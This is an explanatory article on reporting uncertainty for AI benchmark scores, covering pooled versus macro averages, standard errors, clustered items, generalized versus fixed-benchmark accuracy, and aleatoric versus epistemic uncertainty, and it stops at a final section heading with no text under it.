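# Reporting uncertainty for AI benchmark scores when task subgroups differ

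## What a benchmark score is and what an interval around it says

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to measure and compare AI models. The result is usually published as a single number, such as 84% correct. That number is an estimate, because another set of questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. A second attempt at the same questions would often give a different figure too, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, treats an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result and warns that a two-point gap between two models on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise.

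Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty by putting an interval around the estimate. AI leaderboards typically rank models without intervals, but *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes them. Many benchmarks mix subjects, languages or kinds of harm, and a model may do very well on one part and badly on another. An interval around the average describes only the average, so it can badly mislead a reader who cares about one part.

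### Items, runs and judges

Much of the vocabulary is close to standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, defines an item as an individual question or problem and a trial as a single attempt at it, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A run is one pass of a model through a set of items under fixed settings. (The network uses "testing run" more broadly, for a whole set of evaluations.)

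A person, a rule such as a match with the answer key, or another language model must then judge whether each answer counts. A language model judge works from a rubric, which is a written scale with criteria for each level. The network (NAAIMES) advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This check matters because a judge's mistakes directly affect the score, and an interval that depends only on the number of items will not reveal them.

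In a red-team test, people or programs attack a system by looking for inputs that make it do what its developer meant to prevent. The result is again often a share, but it is calculated over attack goals instead of questions, and a judge assesses harm instead of correctness.

A task subgroup is a named part of a benchmark, such as a subject, a language or a harm category, on which performance may differ from the rest. The differences can be large and may not be where people expect them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed the answers of 22 language models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Chemistry questions were markedly harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions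 were for the models.

### One benchmark, two averages

As an example, an invented benchmark has 1,000 items in four task subgroups of very unequal size. A model has answered every item once.

| Task subgroup | Items | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| B | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| C | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| D | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The pooled score is the share of all items answered correctly, 836 out of 1,000, or 83.6%. The macro score is the average of the four subgroup scores, (90 + 80 + 60 + 40) / 4, or 67.5%. Both scores come from the same answers and differ by about 16 points only because they weight the subgroups differently. Group A has 60% of the weight in the pooled score and group D has 2%, while each has 25% in the macro score.

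Which average is better depends on how the model will be used. If users will ask about the four subjects in roughly the benchmark's proportions, the pooled score is the better guide to how often they will get a right answer. If the groups are four languages whose speakers have an equal claim to good service, the macro score is more suitable. *MÖVE* uses a macro average across its datasets. The drawback of macro averaging is that a small group can have a large effect on the score. In the invented benchmark, 20 answers determine a quarter of it.

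### The standard error of a proportion

The usual interval rests on a supposition that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes explicit: the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Let p be the model's expected score on that population. Give each item a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With probability p the score lies 1 − p above its mean, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

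p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent quantities add, so the total number of correct answers among n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error measures how far the score would typically differ from p if someone repeatedly drew n new items. Since p is unknown, analysts use the observed score instead. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning, has 5,000 questions and HumanEval, a test of programming, has 164, so the same score would have a standard error about five and a half times as large on HumanEval as on MATH.

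The central limit theorem supplies the remaining step. The average of many independent scores follows, approximately, a bell-shaped normal distribution around p, and a normal quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time. Whenever the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, p also lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. The 95% confidence interval is accordingly the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the invented benchmark,

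SE = √(0.836 × 0.164 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0117,

or 1.17 percentage points, and the interval on the pooled score is 83.6% plus or minus 2.3 points, from 81.3% to 85.9%.

The method can fail when the assumptions in its derivation don't hold. The shortcut p(1 − p) works only when each answer is scored right or wrong. When judges award partial credit, the analyst has to use the observed variance of the item scores instead. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models had applied the shortcut to fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide. Variances add only if the items are independent, and several questions about one passage of text are not. The distribution of the average score is close to a bell shape only with enough items; 1,000 is enough, but 20 may not be. A percentage alone doesn't reveal any of these problems, so Miller asks evaluators to report the number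 of questions and the standard error beside every score.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose a laboratory many times drew 1,000 new items from the same population, ran the model and computed the interval. The intervals would vary while p stayed the same, and roughly 95% of them would contain p. This long-run rate is the procedure's coverage. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) stress in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* that coverage is a property of the procedure and not of any single interval. The computed interval, 81.3% to 85.9%, either contains p or does not. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced the method in the 1930s, explicitly denied that a computed interval has a 95% probability of containing p.

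A confidence procedure's coverage rate can be correct on average but wrong for a class of cases that anyone can recognise. Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a lost submersible, ten metres long, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two air bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and the rescuers guess that the hatch lies within 1.46 metres of the midpoint between the bubbles. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure because the guess is right for exactly half of all possible pairs of bubbles. But if the bubbles surface half a metre apart, they could have come from almost anywhere on the hull, and the guess is right in only 31% of such cases. If they surface nine metres apart, they must have come from the two ends, and the guess is certain to be right. A rescuer who sees the bubbles and still reports 50% is ignoring the distance between them.

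Even the average rate at which 95% intervals contain the true value depends on the assumptions behind them. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland and colleagues (2016) explain that the 95% applies to repeated valid uses of the procedure, in which the underlying statistical model is true. If the judge misgrades a tenth of the answers, or the items are near-copies of one another, the intervals may contain the true value far less than 95% of the time.

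Few readers fully understand confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made no meaningful difference. García-Pérez and a colleague later criticised the questionnaire and added two statements they considered true, but in a Spanish replication, roughly 50 to 80% of first-year students still endorsed each false statement.

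### Credible intervals, prediction intervals and one-standard-error bars

A Bayesian 95% credible interval lets the analyst say what most people want to say, that p lies inside the interval with probability 95%, given the data, the prior and the model. To compute it, the analyst multiplies the prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each value of p before the test, by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under each value. The rescaled product is the posterior distribution, and its central 95% is a 95% credible interval. In the submersible case, if the hatch is equally likely to be anywhere, the Bayesian interval contains it half the time at every distance between the bubbles. The drawback is that the interval depends on the prior, about which reasonable people may disagree.

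People disagree about how much the distinction matters in practice. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), the computer scientist Ian Arawjo calls it largely irrelevant to practical decisions, since the two kinds of interval are typically the same on large datasets. That is fair for a pooled score on 1,000 items, where the data outweigh any moderate prior. But it is a poor guide for a subgroup of 20 items, where the choice of prior can noticeably change the result.

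A prediction interval is instead a range for an outcome that has not happened yet. In *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024) give the example of a laboratory that measures a substance in the blood of 100 adults from a town and finds a mean of 80 parts per million and a variance of 225. The 95% confidence interval for the town's true mean is 80 plus or minus 3.0. To predict the mean of a second sample, of 200 adults, the laboratory has to allow for sampling error in both the first mean (variance 225/100 = 2.25) and the second (variance 225/200 = 1.125). These variances add up to 3.375, which widens the margin to 3.65.

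For a single new adult, the margin is about 30. *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models* (2019) gives formulas for this margin and the margin for a mean. The margin for a mean is a multiple of S/√n, where S is the standard deviation of individual values and n is the number of observations. The margin for one new observation is the same multiple of S√(1 + 1/n). As n grows, the margin for a mean shrinks towards zero, but the margin for a new observation never falls below that multiple of S, because people still differ from one another however well we know their average.

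A second benchmark of the same size and mix would give a score outside the first score's 95% confidence interval about one time in six, even with no change in the model. Lytsy and colleagues report that many researchers believe about 95% of future averages will fall inside the original interval, but simulations put the figure near 83.4%. The difference between two independent averages from samples of equal size has a standard error √2 times that of either average. The interval's 1.96 standard errors therefore equal only 1.39 standard errors of the difference, and a normally distributed quantity falls within 1.39 standard errors of its mean 83.4% of the time.

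The bars on AI charts often extend one standard error either side of the score. Such bars have a coverage of 68% in large samples and 58% with only three observations, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (2014). They do not show how much individual results vary. The standard deviation measures that, and it does not shrink as the sample grows. Arawjo advises readers to roughly double a one-standard-error bar in their heads before they compare models, but AI companies often leave their bars unlabelled, so readers can't tell whether to double them.

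### What the interval leaves out about group D

The interval from 81.3% to 85.9% contains none of the four subgroup scores. Group A scores above it, groups B and C score below it, and group D's 40% is more than 40 points below its lower end. The calculation is still sound, because it estimates the average and uses only the pooled score and the number of items. Suppose the model had answered all 20 of group D's items correctly and 12 fewer of group A's. Group D would then be its best subgroup instead of its worst, but the pooled score would still be 83.6% and the interval would be the same.

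Group D holds only 2% of the items, so getting all 20 of them right instead of none would raise the pooled score by two points, which is less than the 2.3-point margin. A larger benchmark with the same mix would not help, because the interval would narrow around the average and group D's score would remain as far outside it as before.

Someone deciding whether the model is fit for group D's kind of task therefore learns almost nothing from "83.6%, plus or minus 2.3 points". The 8 correct answers out of 20 in group D are some evidence, but the pooled interval does not show how strong that evidence is, or whether results from the other three groups could help make the estimate more precise. Even for the average, the figure does not specify whether the claim concerns these 1,000 items or the wider population of questions they represent, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Nor does it separate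 the uncertainty that more testing could remove from the uncertainty caused by the model's own randomness. A method with 95% coverage across all items might also fail far more often in group D. If a red team finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though more testing could still reveal some.

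## Deciding what the score is a claim about

A score of 83.6% on the invented benchmark can support several claims. The narrowest is that the model gets about 83.6% of these 1,000 questions right. A broader claim covers similar questions, including ones nobody has written yet. The broadest covers further subjects, treating A, B, C and D as examples of a wider kind. All three claims use the same model answers, but the margin of error grows as the claim gets broader. On a real benchmark, the margin for further subjects can be five times the margin for further questions. The evaluator therefore has to choose the claim before computing an interval.

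### These questions, or questions like them

NIST gives names to the two narrower claims. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers item i correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the n items in the benchmark:

benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Generalized accuracy is the average of the same probability over all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

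The observed score is a sensible estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. When an evaluator repeats a test of benchmark accuracy, only the model's answers can change, but repeating a test of generalized accuracy also means drawing new questions.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example of the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and always fails the other half. It will score exactly 50% every time, so a single run measures its benchmark accuracy with no error. Yet with 1,000 items the usual formula gives a margin of 3.1 points. That margin is correct for generalized accuracy, because another 1,000 questions might include 480 that the model can answer, or 520.

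Real models show the same pattern less strongly. NIST's *New Report* compares several ways of computing intervals for 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the simple-average interval, which uses the ordinary standard error, was much too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, although evaluators could narrow it by running more trials per item or by fitting a mixed model, which needs more assumptions. The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy can also affect a ranking, since two models may differ significantly in the first but not the second.

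The 2.3-point margin in the running example is therefore a margin for generalized accuracy. The margin for benchmark accuracy is almost certainly smaller, but one answer per item can't show how much smaller, because a correct answer may come from an item the model always gets right or from a lucky guess. The benchmark margin would be 2.3 points if every item had the same 83.6% chance of a correct answer, and zero if the model were always right or always wrong on each item.

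Which accuracy to report depends on who will use the score. Ye recommends the fixed benchmark as the target for reporting a result on a published test, comparing two models on the same problems or auditing an item bank. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that on most evaluations people care about the underlying ability and not the specific questions, so the margin of error has to reflect the choice of questions. Generalized accuracy is the better default for anyone choosing a model, since its users will ask it new questions. Choosing generalized accuracy by mistake also does less harm. Its interval is merely too cautious for the fixed benchmark, but an interval built for the fixed benchmark overstates how much anyone knows about new questions.

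### Related items carry less information

Even for generalized accuracy, 2.3 points is right only if each item was drawn separately from the population. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten answers about one passage give less information about the model than ten answers about ten different passages.

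The loss is easy to calculate when every group of related items, or cluster, has the same size m. Let σ² be the variance of one item's score and ρ the correlation between the scores of two items in the same cluster. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

A benchmark of n items has n/m such clusters. If the clusters are independent, their variances add, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

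(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* (Bilukha, 2008) defines it as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance under simple random sampling. The margin of error grows with its square root.

If the 1,000 items of the invented benchmark came in clusters of 10 with ρ = 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The margin would be multiplied by the square root of 1.9, about 1.38, and rise from 2.3 points to about 3.2. The benchmark would be as informative as about 526 independent items. With ρ = 1, every item in a cluster would give the same result, so each cluster would count as a single item and the margin would be 7.3 points.

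A correlation of 0.1 is a moderate assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0.00 and 0.20, with a very wide range. Benchmarks can go well beyond that. In practice clusters differ in size and nobody knows ρ in advance, so Miller computes the clustered standard error directly from the item scores:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

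Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster. A pair raises the sum if both scores are above average or both are below it, and lowers the sum if one is above and the other below. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

Miller applied this formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. From the MGSM ratio, the design effect formula implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The same correlation would widen the running example's margin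 to 4.3 points. Evaluators can compute clustered standard errors with Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* documents.

The formula also matters to people who write benchmarks. Bilukha compared designs for health surveys, in which teams visit clusters of children. With a correlation of about 0.21 within clusters, examining 3 children in each of 67 clusters (201 children) gives a slightly narrower interval than examining 30 in each of 30 clusters (900 children). By the same arithmetic, when questions about the same passage are strongly related, a benchmark gains more precision from a new passage than from another question about an old one.

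Repeated runs of the same question form a cluster too. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. The typical correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4. An interval that treats the 495 results for each model as independent is therefore about half as wide as it should be for new problems. For the 99 fixed problems, the same interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts stable differences in difficulty as noise. Using intervals that allowed for the clusters, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard.

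Correlation alone is no reason to widen an interval. Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) that whether to adjust depends on how the data were produced. When the reason for adjusting is sampling, it makes sense only if the population contains clusters that are missing from the sample. They simulated a population of ten million units in 100 clusters and drew about 100,000 units at random, so that every cluster was in the sample. The clustered standard error of the estimated effect was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004, and the ordinary one was correct. An evaluator can see from the data that clustering would change the standard error, but has to know how the data were produced to decide whether to cluster.

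The passages in a reading benchmark are clearly a sample, because the benchmark could have used others. Whether to treat subjects or languages as a sample depends on the claim. Miller groups MGSM's items by problem, which treats the problems as a sample but the ten languages as fixed. To support a claim about mathematics in other languages, an analysis would have to treat the languages as a sample too.

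### Further subjects of the same kind

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects. In *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) ran six small open-weight models on all the questions and computed the uncertainty of the macro score in two ways. The first treats the 14,042 answers as independent. The second assumes that each subject has its own success rate and that the 57 rates are drawn from a wider population of subjects, and it gives margins four to seven times as large.

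The table shows both, in percentage points. The last column gives a simpler check that treats the 57 subject scores as 57 observations and multiplies their standard deviation by 1.96/√57.

| Model | Macro score | Standard deviation of subject scores | Margin, independent items | Margin, subjects vary (Lin and colleagues) | Margin from the spread of subject scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 9.7 | 0.82 | 3.29 | 2.5 |
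| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 15.0 | 0.83 | 4.79 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 16.9 | 0.82 | 5.20 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 11.7 | 0.82 | 4.01 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 15.5 | 0.75 | 5.26 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 12.3 | 0.72 | 4.70 | 3.2 |

The comparison between 0.72–0.83 and 3.29–5.26 is not quite fair because the larger figures come from a conservative bound. Lin and colleagues use an inequality that guarantees coverage without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is √(2 ln 40) ≈ 2.72 instead of 1.96, which alone widens the interval by 39%. They also replace each item's variance, p(1 − p), with its maximum, 1/4, and make a similar substitution for the variance between subjects.

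The figures in the last column do not include these safety margins and are still 2.5 to 4.4 points, three to five times the margin for independent items, so most of the gap is real. The calculation needs no extra term for the limited number of questions in each subject because the spread already includes that noise.

That noise probably doesn't explain most of the spread. MMLU has about 246 questions per subject on average, so noise would give a subject's score a standard deviation of only about 3 points, while the observed standard deviations range from 9.7 to 16.9. Gemma 2 9B scored 39% in its worst subject and 95% in its best. Lin and colleagues also split each subject's questions randomly into two halves, 500 times, and checked whether subjects that were easy in one half were easy in the other. Within MMLU's four broad domains, the average correlations between halves ranged from 0.66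 to 0.95.

For Qwen3 8B, then, the margin should be roughly 0.7 points for a claim about questions in these 57 subjects and 3 to 5 points for a claim about academic subjects in general. Writing more questions in the same subjects would shrink the smaller margin but barely change the larger one. Halving the larger margin would take about four times as many subjects.

Lin and colleagues hold the four domains fixed, so their margins cover further subjects within the sciences, the humanities, the social sciences and a mixed remainder, but not new domains. The margins are also somewhat too small because they leave out the error in estimating how much scores vary between subjects. A stronger model that scored above 90% in nearly every subject would have a smaller margin for further subjects, because its scores would vary less.

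The invented benchmark has a macro score of 67.5%. For new questions in the same four subjects, the margin is about 6 points, mostly because group D has only 20 items. For other subjects, the margin depends on the spread of the four subject scores, 90, 80, 60 and 40. Their standard deviation is 22.2 points, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 11.1. Because four scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18, based on Student's t distribution. The margin is then about 35 points, and the interval runs from 32% to beyond 100%. Four subjects are too few to support a claim about subjects in general, however many questions each contains. A prediction for one new subject would be even less certain.

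### Estimating the full score from a subset

Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so an evaluator may run a random part of it to estimate the full score. In this case, variation between subjects doesn't widen the margin of error in the same way. Suppose MMLU's 57 subjects happen to suit a model unusually well. This raises the model's full score and its expected score on a random subset by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

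The algebra is short. Let the full benchmark have N items and the subset n. In the difference between the subset average and the full average, each item in the subset has weight 1/n − 1/N, and each of the others has weight −1/N. The weights add up to

n(1/n − 1/N) − (N − n)/N = 0.

Anything that shifts the expected score of every item equally is multiplied by this sum and disappears. A random subset may still contain more easy questions than the whole benchmark does, and this is the only error left to allow for. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, the difference is no larger than

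√( (N − n)/(2nN) × ln 40 ).

Running 5,000 of MMLU's 14,042 items, or 35.6% of the full benchmark, gives a bound of 1.54 points. The bound falls to zero when n equals N.

This bound is conservative too. For all six models, the actual error from a random 5,000-item subset stayed within 1.11 points in 95% of cases, and it exceeded 1.54 points in less than 1%. The standard formula for sampling without replacement gives the same 1.11 points for a model that answers about half the questions correctly:

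1.96 × √( 0.25/5,000 × (1 − 5,000/14,042) ) ≈ 0.0111.

The margin is large for small subsets. With 250 items, the bound is 8.51 points, and the largest of the six observed errors was 6.17 points.

The margin of 1.54 points is based on fewer answers than the margin of 3 to 5 points for further subjects, but it is smaller because it applies to a much narrower claim. An evaluator who runs 5,000 items and reports "74%, plus or minus 1.5 points" has estimated the model's MMLU score. To make a claim about academic knowledge in general from the same run, the evaluator would also have to include the uncertainty about subjects.

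### Benchmarks are rarely random samples

An evaluator who draws a random subset really does sample, but the intervals for generalized accuracy and for further subjects assume a random draw that usually never took place. People wrote or collected the questions and chose the subjects. One can reasonably object that a 95% interval then has no clear meaning, since there is no population from which the items came and no procedure to repeat.

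The facts behind the objection are well supported. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 7.0% used random sampling for all their items, and 17.1% used it at least in part. Another 12.3% relied wholly on readily available datasets. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of the benchmarks the objection did not yet arise.

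*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for generalizing from a benchmark score. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on the test questions, and must contain enough items drawn independently from one distribution. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, such as a random sample from an existing population. A claim about other problems of the same broad type needs assumptions beyond these sampling conditions.

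When these conditions fail, a score can be biased, and standard errors do not measure bias. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model solves problems with large numbers, which language models struggle with. An interval computed from AIME answers would be just as narrow if the model failed every problem with large numbers.

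The objection weakens the 95% figure, but it is a poor reason to go back to the narrower margin. That margin, the one for benchmark accuracy, is correct only for a claim about these particular questions. An evaluator who uses it to describe the model's ability assumes that the choice of questions made no difference, which is a stronger assumption than random sampling. The wider interval at least estimates how much the score would vary if someone drew new items at random from a population that these items represent. When the items are hand-picked, it is usually best to treat the wider interval as a minimum.

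Hand-picking items can occasionally make a score more precise than a random draw would. More than half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used targeted sampling at least in part, meaning that their designers mapped out the task and deliberately covered its parts. If the designers fixed the invented benchmark's mix of 600, 300, 80 and 20 items in advance, chance could not have given it too many items from easy subjects, and the standard error of the pooled score falls from 1.17 points to 1.12. That gain is tiny compared with the effect of clusters or of varying subjects.

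The objection is more serious for subjects than for questions, because an evaluator can usually describe what another similar question would look like, but it is much less clear where a 58th MMLU subject would come from. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one benchmark can't prove their central assumption that the subjects within a domain are interchangeable. The 3 to 5 points support the conclusion that 0.7 is far too small more strongly than they support an exact margin.

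Evaluators can reduce the problem by naming a narrow population. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent public problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and later dropped one because its data were incomplete. The closest population they could define was the site's public, non-premium problems released in the period ending 22 March 2026. They note that even for that population, their set is a census of one period rather than a random sample, so they report the margin for the fixed problems alongside the margin for new problems.

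## Separating randomness from ignorance

The 2.3-point margin on the invented benchmark has two causes: the model's own randomness and the limited number of questions. Rerunning the same questions would reduce the effect of the randomness but give no information about new questions. Anyone deciding how to spend a testing budget therefore needs to know how much each cause contributes.

Researchers call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is sure that the chance of rain is 50%, the remaining uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If the forecaster instead estimates a 20% chance from very little data, the estimate itself is uncertain, and that uncertainty is epistemic. On this standard account,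 more knowledge can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that randomness is irreducible only within a chosen model of the problem, since a richer model might explain part of what a simpler one treats as noise.

### Two ways to split a prediction's uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers mostly apply these terms to a single prediction. Suppose several predictors, such as separately trained copies of a network, each estimate the probability that the answer to a question is yes. Researchers treat disagreement between the predictors as ignorance and the uncertainty within each forecast as randomness.

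The more common split uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. Let p̄ be the average of the predictors' probabilities. The total uncertainty is H(p̄), the entropy of the average forecast. The aleatoric part is the average of H(p) over the predictors, also called the expected entropy, and the epistemic part is whatever remains. Writing out both entropies and subtracting gives

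H(p̄) − average of H(p) = average of [ p log₂(p/p̄) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − p̄)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predictor's forecast lies from the average forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Its average is the mutual information between the outcome and the predictor, meaning the number of bits about the outcome that one would expect to gain by learning which predictor is right. So

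total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

If two predictors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same event, their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the other 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both predictors give 0.5 instead, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric because the predictors agree. Someone who sees only the average forecast can't distinguish the two cases.

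The other standard split uses variance. An outcome scored 1 or 0 has variance p̄(1 − p̄) under the average forecast. The average of p² equals p̄² plus the variance of p across predictors, so

average of p(1 − p) = p̄ − average of p² = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p),

and therefore

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + Var(p).

The average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part and Var(p) is the epistemic part. For the predictors at 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of 0.25 is the sum of an aleatoric part of 0.09 and an epistemic part of 0.16.

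The epistemic share is thus 53% by entropy and 64% by variance for the same two forecasts. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces such differences to the choice of loss function, the rule that sets the penalty for a wrong forecast. A logarithmic penalty gives entropy, and a squared error gives variance. "53% of the uncertainty is epistemic" therefore has no meaning unless the writer names the measure.

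### From one answer to a whole score

A model's uncertainty about an answer is different from an evaluator's uncertainty about a score. After a million answers, an evaluator can know a model's accuracy almost exactly, even if the model guessed on every question. On a 20-item test, the evaluator has only 20 answers from which to estimate accuracy, even if the model is 99% sure of each one.

The model's uncertainty can also be poor at predicting its mistakes. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) estimated both parts of the variance split from the internals of language models and tested whether they predicted wrong answers. They measured the chance that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty than a right one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The combined estimate averaged 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where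 several answers seem plausible, but was close to 0.5 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

The variance split is still useful to an evaluator once items take the place of predictors. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers item i correctly, and suppose the items come independently from a population in which pᵢ has mean μ. Two variances matter:

- σ²(between) is the variance of pᵢ from item to item. It is large when the model finds some items easy and others hard.
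- σ²(within) is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is large when the model's result on the same item changes from run to run.

By the same algebra as before, they add up to μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen item. Now suppose the evaluator runs each item K times and averages the results. An item's average differs from μ partly because the item is easier or harder than most, with variance σ²(between), and partly because of luck in the K runs, with variance σ²(within)/K. Averaging over n independent items divides both by n:

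SE² = σ²(between)/n + σ²(within)/(nK).

With K = 1 this is the usual μ(1 − μ)/n. For benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed, the first term disappears.

The formula shows why the cause of the uncertainty can't be identified from a single run. On a hypothetical coin-flip benchmark of 1,000 items, the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. In the extreme case from Ye, the model always answers half of the items correctly and always fails the rest. One run of either benchmark produces about 500 right answers and a margin of 3.1 points for new questions, so the two can't be distinguished from that run alone. A second run distinguishes them, because about half of the results change on the coin-flip benchmark and none change on Ye's. After five runs, the margin for new questions falls to 1.4 points on the coin-flip benchmark and remains 3.1 points on Ye's.

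Two runs are also enough to estimate the two variances. The runs give different results on item i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so σ²(within) can be estimated as half the share of items whose result changes. Suppose a second run on the invented benchmark also scores 83.6%, but the result changes on 120 of the 1,000 items. Then σ²(within) is about 0.06. The variance of a single answer is 0.836 × 0.164 ≈ 0.137, which leaves about 0.077 for σ²(between). The table shows the resulting 95% margins, in percentage points, for tests with the same mix of items.

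| Items | Runs per item | Answers | Margin for new questions | Margin for the questions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Rerunning the model on the same 1,000 items cannot bring the margin for new questions below 1.7 points. For a given number of answers, new items reduce the margin at least as much as repeated runs. But good items can be expensive to write, and a published benchmark has a fixed number of them, so extra runs are often the only option.

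How precisely an evaluator can estimate randomness also depends on how they use the runs. One method is to compute the total score of each run and measure how much the totals vary, but five runs give only five totals. Another is to measure how much the results vary on each question and then average over questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta compares the two methods by simulating five runs of 100 coin-flip questions. Both are right on average, but the variance of the estimate from run totals was about 500 times as large.

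### Where the noise comes from in practice

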